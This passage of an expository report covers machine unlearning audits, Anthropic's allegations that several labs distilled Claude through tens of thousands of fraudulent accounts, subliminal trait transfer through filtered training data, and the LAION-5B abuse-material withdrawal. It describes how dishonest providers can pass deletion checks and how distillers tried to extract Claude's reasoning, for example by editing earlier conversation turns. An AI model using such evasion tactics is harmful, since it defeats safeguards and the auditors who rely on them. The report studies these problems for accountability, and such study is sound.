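They conclude that unlearning is a property of the process that produced a model, so an auditor has to examine that process. This seems right about proof, but the weights can still provide evidence. If the woman's photos can still be extracted from them, the provider has to explain why. The argument also doesn't undermine the (ε, δ) guarantee, because the guarantee compares the probabilities of the outcomes of two procedures, not two particular sets of weights. But someone still has to check that the provider ran the procedure it claims.

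### Training records

The provider can document the process by logging intermediate versions of the model during training, together with the batch and settings it used for each step. The auditor then repeats some or all of the steps and checks that each leads to the next saved version. Different computers round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies.

The provider must begin logging before training starts, or retrain from scratch with logging on. The auditor needs access to the data and, to check the whole log, as much computing power as the training took. The auditor can then confirm that the listed data could have produced the model. Thudi and colleagues point out that the log cannot formally prove that no other data was used, since a provider might find a substitute batch for every step that used the deleted photos.

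Zhang and colleagues found that a dishonest provider could exploit this in practice. The provider could pass both the planted-marker check and the strictest check of training logs, with no discrepancy, while the model still learned much of what the deleted data had taught it. Such a model had at least a 99.7% chance of passing the marker check, about the same as an honestly retrained one.

This undermines the checks as proof, but a provider trying to save money would have little reason to cheat this way. The dishonest process that passed both checks took slightly longer than honest retraining, and in the ordinary tests it made the model no more accurate. A second process was much faster and kept nearly all of the original accuracy, but it failed the marker check and could satisfy the log check only if the auditor tolerated small discrepancies. An auditor who combined markers with a log would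 therefore have caught the faster form of cheating, at least in these experiments on small image models. Exact matches may also be rarer than the Lego story suggests. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study that found them infeasible under certain conditions.

### Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

A training log also exposes everyone's data to the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider convince others that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or the model.

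The system built by Eisenhofer and colleagues starts with an empty dataset. Each time the provider adds data, it publishes short digital fingerprints of the dataset and the model, along with a proof that training on that data turned the old model into the new one. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the data, but the provider can't change the data later without changing the fingerprint. When the woman asks for deletion, the provider proves that it ran the agreed unlearning program and that her photo has moved from the dataset to a list of deleted items. Every later proof must show that nothing on that list is back in the dataset.

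These proofs offer excellent security but are extremely slow. It took 4 minutes and 32 seconds to prove the training of a linear regression, one of the simplest statistical models, on 100 data points with ten features each. A neural network with four hidden neurons has about 50 weights, compared with billions in a language model, and proving its training took 24 minutes and 16 seconds. A user needed almost seven minutes to check that proof.

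Newer systems are faster. Wang and colleagues proved one training step on 50 examples in less than a second, for a similarly tiny network with four hidden neurons. Their proof is 192 bytes long, and anyone can check it in 0.2 seconds, however many steps it covers. But the time needed to produce the proof grows with the number of steps, so a million steps would take about 11 days at that rate, even for a network this small.

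The system is also designed to stop providers from choosing convenient batches. Publicly verifiable random numbers determine which examples go into each batch, and the provider has to flag any remaining example whose gradient is very close to the deleted one's. How to handle the flagged examples is an open problem. If another user uploaded nearly the same photo, removing it too would interfere with data that its owner never asked to delete.

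A proof of this kind also covers only the program that the parties agreed on. For a linear regression, Eisenhofer and colleagues took almost five minutes to prove deletion by retraining, but 53 seconds to prove it with a program that pushes the model away from the deleted data, much like gradient ascent. The faster proof is just as valid, but it proves that the provider ran an approximate method, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues' results suggest that such a method may leave much of the deleted data's influence in the model.

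Trusted hardware could replace these slow proofs. Some processors have a sealed area that the computer's owner can't tamper with, and they can sign a statement about which program ran there. The provider would run both training and unlearning inside the sealed area and give users the signed statement. This avoids producing a mathematical proof, but the provider has to train on such hardware from the start, and users have to trust its manufacturer. Eisenhofer and colleagues also list other drawbacks: limited memory, difficulties with the graphics processors that AI training depends on, and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Hardware seems the more realistic option for large models, though it would provide weaker evidence than a mathematical proof.

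### What an audit can reveal

Audits can compromise the privacy of the people they are meant to protect. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) considers a provider and an auditor who distrust each other. The provider may falsify evidence, but a curious auditor can infer sensitive facts about the model and its training data, even with limited access. The paper uses information theory to argue that auditing a model through its behavior reduces privacy.

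An answer that helps an auditor decide whether a photo has been removed from a model probably also gives some indication of whether the photo was ever there. If the model was trained on photos of an addiction clinic's patients, revealing that a person's photo was included would by itself be a serious disclosure. The deletion request is also sensitive, because others can learn from it that the person wanted something removed.

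Comparing a model before and after unlearning may also reduce the privacy of people who never asked for deletion. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, found that someone who can query both versions can learn more about which of the remaining items were in the training data than from either version alone. Several of the checks rely on this comparison, including the one Zhou and colleagues propose. A provider could limit the risk by letting only a regulator query both versions, but then everyone else would have to trust the regulator.

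Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measured the conflict in language models. As evidence of deletion, the provider shows that the deleted passages have become much less likely in the unlearned model than in the original, while other passages have become only slightly less likely. But a large drop can make the model respond oddly to the deleted passages, and an outsider may notice. The researchers tested eleven unlearning methods on evidence of deletion, leakage to outsiders, forgetting and the model's remaining abilities, and none did well on all four. Negative preference optimization, for example, did well on the first three but damaged the model's other knowledge.

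Tiwary and colleagues then added a procedure that improved most of the scores. The original model drafts each answer, and the system rejects the draft if the unlearned model assigns it a much lower probability than the original does. This hides the oddities from outsiders, but the provider can still show the gap. The provider also keeps running the original model, which retains everything it learned from the deleted data. The procedure only suppresses what the model learned, so a regulator who accepted the gap as proof of deletion would be mistaken.

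### Copies that no proof covers

Even a flawless cryptographic proof covers only one dataset and one model. The provider could keep the old weights on a backup drive and still produce a valid proof about the new ones. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat secure erasure, meaning proof that a computer no longer stores something, as a separate and difficult problem. The auditor also needs to know that the model under examination is the one customers use, which Zhou and colleagues' method does not cover.

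Data that has already left the provider is even harder to control. Wang and colleagues concede that no system can stop a provider with direct access to people's data from secretly passing it on. They consider this unlikely, because data gives a company an edge over its competitors. The OkCupid case is a reason to doubt that companies guard data so closely, since Clarifai paid nothing for the photos.

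The same problem affects models, since even a perfect proof about Paravision's new software would not have applied to any older versions that customers had installed.

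## Claude's outputs in other companies' models

A company can acquire abilities from another company's model without having a copy of it. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude, its family of language models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers in more than 16 million exchanges, in order to improve their own models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once.

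In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven companies (Anthropic, 2026, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*). The June and September figures can't be added together because they cover different periods and their counts for Alibaba overlap.

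| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
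| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not named | no count; bought transcripts from resellers |

Anthropic says it traced the February accounts through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in Moonshot's case, details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is fairly specific evidence that the companies collected answers, but it comes from a competitor, and outsiders can't inspect the account records. It is weaker evidence of how much the answers contributed to any finished model. For example, most of the exchanges attributed to Zhipu during ten days in June cleaned up material it had already collected.

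The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had not responded to the state-run Global Times when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless and said that American companies also use distillation and that some have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry's reported comments did not address the fake accounts.

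### How an ability passes through text

A language model learns from a text by predicting it one token at a time. When a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answer, the error for each token is

error = −log p

where p is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher wrote. If p is 10%, the error is 2.3, and raising p to 50% lowers it to 0.7. Suppose the teacher always begins fixing a software bug by writing a short test that reproduces it. The weight changes that reduce the error over thousands of such answers will tend to make the student start with a test as well, even on bugs the teacher never saw. The student's weights can differ from the teacher's in number and arrangement, so a search for copied weights would find nothing.

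The laboratories particularly wanted the reasoning Claude writes out before it answers, because it shows the student model each step. Xu Chao (许超), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic tested how much this reasoning helps. A student trained on one Claude model's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 71.8% when trained on summaries of the reasoning.

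Claude can also influence a model that was not trained on Claude's text. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that its own model could learn from the grades. Zhipu allegedly used Claude to score and filter training data, and Alibaba allegedly used it to help with research on model design. Paravision's old face recognition model may similarly have sorted photos for its replacement. If a court ordered these companies to delete every answer they had collected from Claude and retrain, the new models could still benefit from Claude's grades and from what the engineers had learned.

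Anthropic says some resellers save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them to laboratories, so deleting every copy would have to include those held by the resellers and all their buyers. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and showed the customers Claude's responses as if they came from Moonshot's Kimi model. Some requests contained working passwords for company systems, which Anthropic therefore received. The owners could undo part of that exposure by changing the passwords, but they would first have to learn of it, and Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told them.

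### What the countermeasures have changed

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic reported early evidence that new defenses had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Recent Claude models show summaries of their reasoning, and new accounts can't edit earlier parts of a conversation to make the model reveal more. A detection system blocks suspicious requests and, Xu reports, flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate ones. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began, and says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

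These defenses limit future collection but don't affect the transcripts that laboratories already hold or the models they have trained. What a laboratory can still collect also remains somewhat useful. If, for illustration, the student in Anthropic's test had scored 60% before the extra training, the summaries would still have given it more than half the improvement that the full reasoning did. Distillers can also move to another company's model. Zhipu allegedly gave up on Claude Fable because its safeguards against misuse for hacking got in the way, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's best one.

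The US government's measures have also been mostly preventive. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI. It recommended that American developers detect suspicious accounts, share information, and subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. Altered responses could make a distiller's new training data less useful, but a legitimate customer wrongly flagged would get worse answers without knowing why.

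Some details in the advisory are unreliable. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but anyone trying to establish which model learned from which would need more accurate dates.

On November 19, a Commerce Department rule took effect that requires licenses for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips in overseas data centers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is late, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and that the rule could delay it further. But in the same week Z.AI released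 GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model. A company that loses access to Claude can keep improving its existing models and building on anything they learned from Claude.

Congress has considered going further. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), as of mid-October the government had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, over distillation. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to do so and Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

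One proposal, a section of the Senate's defense bill, does deal with models that already exist. It would stop the Pentagon from using models by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Zhou notes that it also covers "derivative models", whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. This extends further down the chain of derived models than the Everalbum order did. However, the ban would apply to only one department and would not require anyone to delete the models. The Pentagon would also have to find out which models a supplier had distilled from, and suppliers may not know.

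### Why published weights cannot be recalled

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer at once, and a regulator can order it to. Several Chinese developers instead publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model offline, and the developer cannot switch it off. Removing the weights from a download site stops new downloads from that site, but people who already have them can keep using them, share them, or fine-tune the model and publish the result under a new name. Tracing these derived models does not remove them from circulation.

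Even the developer's full cooperation would not help much. Nief, Fu and colleagues at the University of Chicago ran the experiments in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family that is older than the alleged campaigns. To withdraw that model, Alibaba would have to ask the researchers, and every other user it could identify, to delete their copies and anything made from them. Anthropic warns that open release lets distilled capabilities spread beyond any government's control. Most of the effects of unauthorized use on a model can therefore realistically be undone only before its weights are published.

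### Detecting a teacher's watermark in a student

A watermark could provide evidence that a laboratory had trained on a model's answers, and not just collected them. In a common design, before the model writes each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to mark about half the vocabulary as "green", then makes those tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. Ordinary text of 1,000 tokens should contain about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. A count of 600 would be over six standard deviations above average, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion texts.

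A student model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the preference for green tokens. The preference may be very weak, so the tester has to collect more text. If 51% of the student's tokens are green, that could easily be chance in a sample of 1,000, but in a sample of 100,000 it is more than six standard deviations above the expected number. The tester also has to discard repeated phrases, or they will count the same accidental preference many times.

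In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on instructions and answers written by another model whose output was watermarked. They could detect that it had trained on watermarked text with a p-value below 0.00001, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. At that threshold, the test would wrongly flag about one in 100,000 models that had never trained on such text.

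Watermark detection has a much lower false positive rate than most membership inference, but the teacher model's developer has to add the watermark before anyone collects the answers. Rewording the answers with another model would weaken the watermark. A positive result doesn't show how much the student model gained or how the laboratory got the text. Ordinary users post chatbot answers online, so the developer would still need account records to prove fraud. A positive result could establish that a deletion mandate should apply to a model, but it wouldn't help remove anything from that model.

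### Traits that survive filtering

If a laboratory keeps some of a teacher model's outputs and filters out the objectionable ones, a student trained on the rest can still pick up the teacher's traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those lists named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before, even though the lists contained nothing about animals.

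Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with other animals and models. They gave the teacher an instruction such as "You love cats" and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They threw out every response that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the rest. The student started as the same model as the teacher but never saw the instruction. After the fine-tuning, they asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each.

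The results depended heavily on how they trained the student. They mostly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, A and B:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

Here α sets the size of the correction, and r, the rank, sets how many numbers the developer can adjust. For a layer with 4,000 × 4,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training with a teacher that had a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the team fine-tuned all the weights, and it never appeared when the preference was for dolphins or with Meta's Llama 3.1.

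It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before each conversation. The 50.4% student had trained with Qwen's standard prompt. When the team tested it without a system prompt, it mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. An auditor who used the wrong prompt could conclude that the student had not picked up the trait.

The starting weights also matter, since Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. Their explanation is that two models with the same starting weights store numbers and animals in the same entangled way, so an adjustment that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also moves its other preferences towards the teacher's. In a model with different weights, the same numbers lead to different adjustments. This would explain why the effect did not appear across different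 base models, but not why it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

Hidden signals of this kind are probably a minor concern in the Chinese laboratories' models. Anthropic has not published Claude's weights, so those models presumably started from different weights. They would have learned mostly from the visible content of Claude's answers, and training on that content works across base models. A filter that removed it would also remove what made the answers worth collecting.

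Subliminal learning matters more when a developer replaces its own tainted model. If a regulator orders a company to delete a chatbot fine-tuned on private messages, the company might go back to the original base model and fine-tune it on the chatbot's old answers, after removing everything that looks private. Because the two models share their starting weights, the replacement could inherit tendencies that no reader would find in the filtered answers. Nief and colleagues cite Schrodi and others, who eliminated the effect by ignoring, during training, the tokens where the teacher's and student's predictions differed. That requires running both models, so the company would have to keep the tainted one until the replacement was trained. Training the replacement without any of the chatbot's answers would be safer.

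### Whether learning from outputs justifies deletion

Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate training method. The commerce ministry argues that companies everywhere learn from each other's models, and that the United States objects only when Chinese companies do it. This argument has some merit as a defense of the technique, since engineers have long studied competitors' products. But using false identities to get around a ban is different from distilling a model whose developer has published the weights for others to use. Claude's answers may have little or no copyright protection, because American law protects human authorship, but the case about resold telephone listings suggests that a contract can restrict their use even so.

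The charge of hypocrisy is harder to answer. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusations alongside the company's own settlement over pirated books. American courts can refuse an injunction to a claimant who has acted wrongfully in the same matter, though a judge might well treat the books as a separate matter. Still, in both cases the clearest wrong was how the company got the text it then used to train a model. Judge Alsup held that Anthropic's training was lawful, and Anthropic paid the authors and kept its models. By the same reasoning, a court could make Alibaba pay for what it took through fake accounts and let it keep Qwen.

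Anthropic could reply that Claude's answers help others build a rival to Claude, whereas the authors' books did not help Anthropic build a rival author. But Judge Alsup rejected the argument that training is unlawful because it leads to competing works. Judge Chhabria's approach, which gives significant weight to market harm, would help both Anthropic and the authors who sue it. Anthropic's claim to have other companies' models destroyed as ill-gotten gains therefore seems weak, while its claims to compensation and to an end to the fake accounts are stronger.

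Anthropic also argues that distilled models are dangerous because they don't inherit Claude's safeguards against misuse, such as seeking help with biological weapons. In Christina Lee's terms, this is a case for a recall, not disgorgement. The argument doesn't depend on how Anthropic got its own training data, but a regulator would need evidence that the particular model is dangerous, whether or not it learned from Claude. The regulator would also need authority over a company in China, and could recall only the copies that the company still controls.

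## LAION-5B: withdrawing a dataset that had already been copied

People can copy a published dataset as easily as published weights, and they can use each copy to train new models. LAION-5B is probably the best-known dataset that its publisher has tried to withdraw. The nonprofit LAION released it in 2022 as a research index of more than 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, with the text that accompanied each picture. LAION took the links from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. It did not distribute the pictures, so developers had to download them themselves before training a model.

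A link in the index stops working when the website removes the picture, but any copy a developer has already downloaded stays on the developer's disk.

### The discovery and the cleaned release

On December 20, 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a report by its chief technologist. The report found that the LAION-5B index included links to child sexual abuse material. Nobody could have given permission to train on these images, since possessing them is a crime in most countries.

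Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with lists of known abuse images. He then used classifiers and similarity searches to find other possible abuse images, which outside parties checked. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties validated 1,008.

LAION took the index down on December 19, the day before the report came out. In its statement, LAION (2023) called the withdrawal temporary. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it said that Article 17 of the GDPR required such data to be deleted immediately. It urged everyone who had the index to delete it or remove the suspect links.

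LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024. It had removed 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million, after comparing the index with fingerprint lists from Stanford and from child protection organizations in Britain and Canada (LAION, 2024). The removed links included Stanford's 1,008. LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit, because many of the links were probably dead by then.

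The limit applies only to pictures on the lists, and a list can't include an abuse image that nobody has reported. LAION partly addressed this with a much broader filter, which removed about 65 million more entries that a classifier had rated as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. For a stricter version of the index, it removed about 176 million entries to exclude most pornography.

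LAION could do all this without opening any suspect pictures because it already had a fingerprint of every picture in the index. It had computed them in early 2023 so that nobody could later swap in a false picture. Without the fingerprints, it would have had to download the pictures again, including any illegal ones still online.

### The copies that LAION did not control

The cleaned release did not change copies people had already downloaded. LAION says in *Questions, answered* that it cannot act on past releases shared through torrents, which pass files directly between users. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set of pictures also had abuse material, "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it".

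People who hold old copies can clean them by comparing them with LAION's new index and deleting every entry that no longer appears there. The two versions differ by tens of millions of entries, so the comparison doesn't reveal which few led to illegal pictures. The design is sensible, but it depends on people choosing to use it, and LAION had no list of everyone who held a copy.

Some newer datasets come with such a list. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of recordings for deepfake research, will go only to verified researchers, whose names its creators will record. If a participant withdraws, the creators will tell every recipient to delete that person's data, and the recipients' contracts require them to do so. But the creators acknowledge that they can't recall copies already distributed.

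LAION now asks people who download the cleaned index to state their affiliation, so it would know whom to contact next time. But the index's license lets recipients pass it on, and *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes another dataset that researchers have already built from it.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Several well-known image generators were trained on parts of LAION-5B. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) lists Midjourney, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway had created with funding from Stability AI, was the most difficult to deal with because its weights were open and people were using it to make abuse images.

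Thiel urged websites to stop offering old versions of Stable Diffusion that lacked safeguards. But *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) quotes Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection as saying "We can't take that back", since many people already had the model on their own computers.

Runway left the model on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, for another eight months, and removed it on August 29, 2024, the day before LAION released the cleaned index. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, though a researcher had asked the company only days earlier why the model was still available. People had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than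 6 million times in the preceding month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Another site, Civitai, still offered it, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

Other users then put copies back on Hugging Face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports more than 3 million monthly downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from that site, presumably of these copies. That figure includes repeat downloads, so there must have been fewer users, but the model was evidently still popular. The paper also reports 10,991 variants of Stable Diffusion models on the two sites, excluding plain copies and variants that few people had downloaded. Not all of these variants come from version 1.5.

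It is unclear how much the illegal pictures contributed to what the model can do. Thiel's report concluded that they probably had some influence. But a model can also combine what it learned from legal pornography with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children, so a version retrained without the 2,236 links might still produce abuse images. Removing pornography from the training data, as LAION did for its stricter release, would probably do more to prevent this.

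Retraining would better address a different complaint, made in the IEEE Spectrum article, that any use of such a model, even to draw something harmless, revictimizes the children whose pictures helped train it.

### What happened to retracted face datasets

Researchers had already studied what happens to datasets after their creators withdraw them. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analyzed 946 papers that cited one of three datasets of faces or people, or something derived from them. Two of the datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had disappeared from their official sites in April 2019 after criticism that the people in them had not consented. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of about 10 million pictures of supposed celebrities, many of whom were fairly ordinary citizens. DukeMTMC was video footage of people on Duke University's campus.

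Both datasets remained in use after they were withdrawn. In a sample of one fifth of the relevant papers, the team found 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives in 2020 and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives, which suggests about 365 and 270 uses in all. Some of these papers may report experiments from before the withdrawal, so the figures may overstate continued use. But the team didn't know of every derivative, and most of its analysis leaves out use by companies that publish nothing.

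The team found no site that still offered the original DukeMTMC. But 72 of the 73 uses were of derivatives, and 63 were of the same one, a set of cropped pictures for recognizing the same person on different cameras. Withdrawing the original had almost no effect on people already using a derivative. Other sites still had the original MS-Celeb-1M, and 20 code repositories offered models trained on it.

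A similar pattern appeared in 2025, when the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 120 images of known victims in NudeNet, a dataset for training software to detect nudity. Maiberg (2025) reports in *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* that the center reviewed 50 academic projects connected with NudeNet and found that 13 had used the dataset, while 29 had used a classifier trained on it.

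Peng and colleagues blame poor communication for part of the continued use. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", which gave researchers no reason to stop using their copies. The license also became unavailable when the website went offline. It had allowed only noncommercial research, yet 18 of the 21 repositories that Peng's team found contained models released under licenses that permit commercial use.

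Retracted research papers have the same problem. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that a widely used collection of scientific papers for training language models includes 12,229 retracted ones. For 115 of the 145 it checked, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A developer could easily remove these papers, but only after looking up their status elsewhere.

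### Tracing a dataset's descendants

Data lineage is easiest to picture as a graph. Every source, dataset and model is a point, and an arrow leads from each to whatever someone made from it. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, on one of the re-uploaded copies, gives enough detail to draw part of the graph for LAION-5B:

LAION-5B → its English-language part → Stable Diffusion 1.1 → 1.2 → 1.5 → a version for filling in missing parts of pictures

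Each version started from the weights of the previous one. The developers of version 1.5 also trained it further on attractive pictures selected from the English-language part of LAION-5B.

A recall would start at the tainted item and follow every arrow forward. Each dataset's holder would have to delete or clean it, and each model's holder would have to delete or retrain it. The graph should also include models that helped choose training data. For example, the program that picked out LAION's attractive pictures has helped companies select pictures for their internal datasets, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026).

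An arrow shows where an effect could have gone, but it doesn't prove that it went there. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) warns about PLIP, a model for medical images, because its training data included 32,000 pictures from LAION-5B. If those had been a random selection, the expected number of pictures from the 2,236 removed links would be

32,000 × 2,236 / 5,850,000,000 ≈ 0.012

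so the chance of even one would be about 1%. The selection wasn't random, but there is little reason to think that medical pictures would include more of them. The IEEE Spectrum article therefore goes too far when it states that every model trained on LAION-5B was trained on abuse material. A recall that treated PLIP like Stable Diffusion would repeat the "no bad bytes" problem at one remove.

A recall also fails wherever an arrow is missing. Suppose that people record each link 80% of the time, independently of the others. An investigator who follows the records can find 80% of the direct descendants, 64% of the next generation and 51% of the one after that. For the fourth generation the share is

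0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

If every item had ten direct descendants, the fourth generation would contain 10,000 items, and the investigator would miss about 5,900 of them. To find 90% of that generation, people would have to record more than 97% of links.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a fourth-generation descendant of LAION-5B along the line shown above. Its second line of descent makes it easier to find, because the investigator needs only one unbroken route. With both lines, the chance of finding it would be about 66% if missing links were independent. They are unlikely to be, since a careless developer may document nothing at all.

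Finding a descendant is also easier than getting someone to delete it. Rite Aid had to pass on a deletion instruction to the companies that had received its images, and a GDPR notice similarly goes from a company to its recipients. If LAION relied on notices being passed along this way, and half the people who received one both complied and passed it on, each step would then work only 40% of the time. About 2.6% of fourth-generation descendants would be deleted. With a central register, LAION could write to all the holders it could trace, and about 20% would be deleted. The register seems well worth having, even though it would still miss most of them.

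### How good the records are

Real records are often worse than in this illustration. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. Its 2023 paper of the same name (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues) reported that popular hosting sites omitted the license for more than 70% of datasets and that more than half of the licenses they did list were wrong. Correcting a license, like identifying a missing parent dataset, requires someone to look up where the data came from. The auditors had to do this by hand, and they could only because earlier papers and websites still described the sources.

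Even finding out which dataset a paper used can be hard. Peng and colleagues could not tell in 42 of 446 cases (9%). They also checked 38 datasets for a permanent identifier, such as the DOI that most journal articles have, and found none.

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name its parent, the model it was derived from, and the site uses this information to build family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on the site and found that licenses tended to become more permissive from parent to child, often in violation of the parent's terms. The study's family trees depend on what uploaders declare, so a model with no declared parent looks like the start of a new family.

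Uploaders can also name the wrong parent model. One archived copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, lists version 1.4 as its base model. The model card traces 1.5 directly to 1.2, so 1.4 is a sibling. An investigator tracing LAION-5B would still find this copy, because both versions descend from the same data. But one looking only for copies of 1.5 could miss it, and one withdrawing 1.4 would include it by mistake.

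Good records can outlast the model they refer to. Hugging Face's *DiffusionLAIR SD1.5*, a later fine-tuned model, still lists the exact revision from Runway's deleted page as its source and gives the address of a replacement copy. This is very useful for tracing the model, but it also helps people find the copy that a recall would try to remove.

### Tracing without records

If nobody recorded which dataset another was derived from, an investigator can compare the items themselves, most simply by looking for identical files. *DIPBox* (2026) examined eight datasets of brain tumor images on Hugging Face, chosen partly because most of them had no description linking them to an earlier dataset. Several contained exactly the same images. This test requires only access to both datasets, but it can't determine which was copied from the other, or whether the images in both came from a common source.

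Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, suggested to O'Brien and Hadero that websites could fingerprint misused models as they already do abuse images. Such a fingerprint identifies exact copies, and someone only has to save it before the original disappears, but it is easy to avoid. The archive with the wrong parent also points to two files of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one identical to Runway's and one with the weights rounded to save space. The rounded file would have a different fingerprint, even though the model works almost the same way.

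Comparing models' behavior is more robust. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena gave two models the same prompts, counted how often both chose the same next word, and checked whether they agreed more often than unrelated models did. In tests on more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the pairs the method identified as parent and child were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of all such pairs.

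This test doesn't need records or a watermark, but the investigator needs access to the suspected parent and to a fair group of unrelated models. The test can compare a distant descendant directly with the original, even if the models between them are missing. However, the resemblance may fade with each round of training. The experiments covered only language models with up to four billion weights, so the error rates may not apply to image generators like Stable Diffusion.

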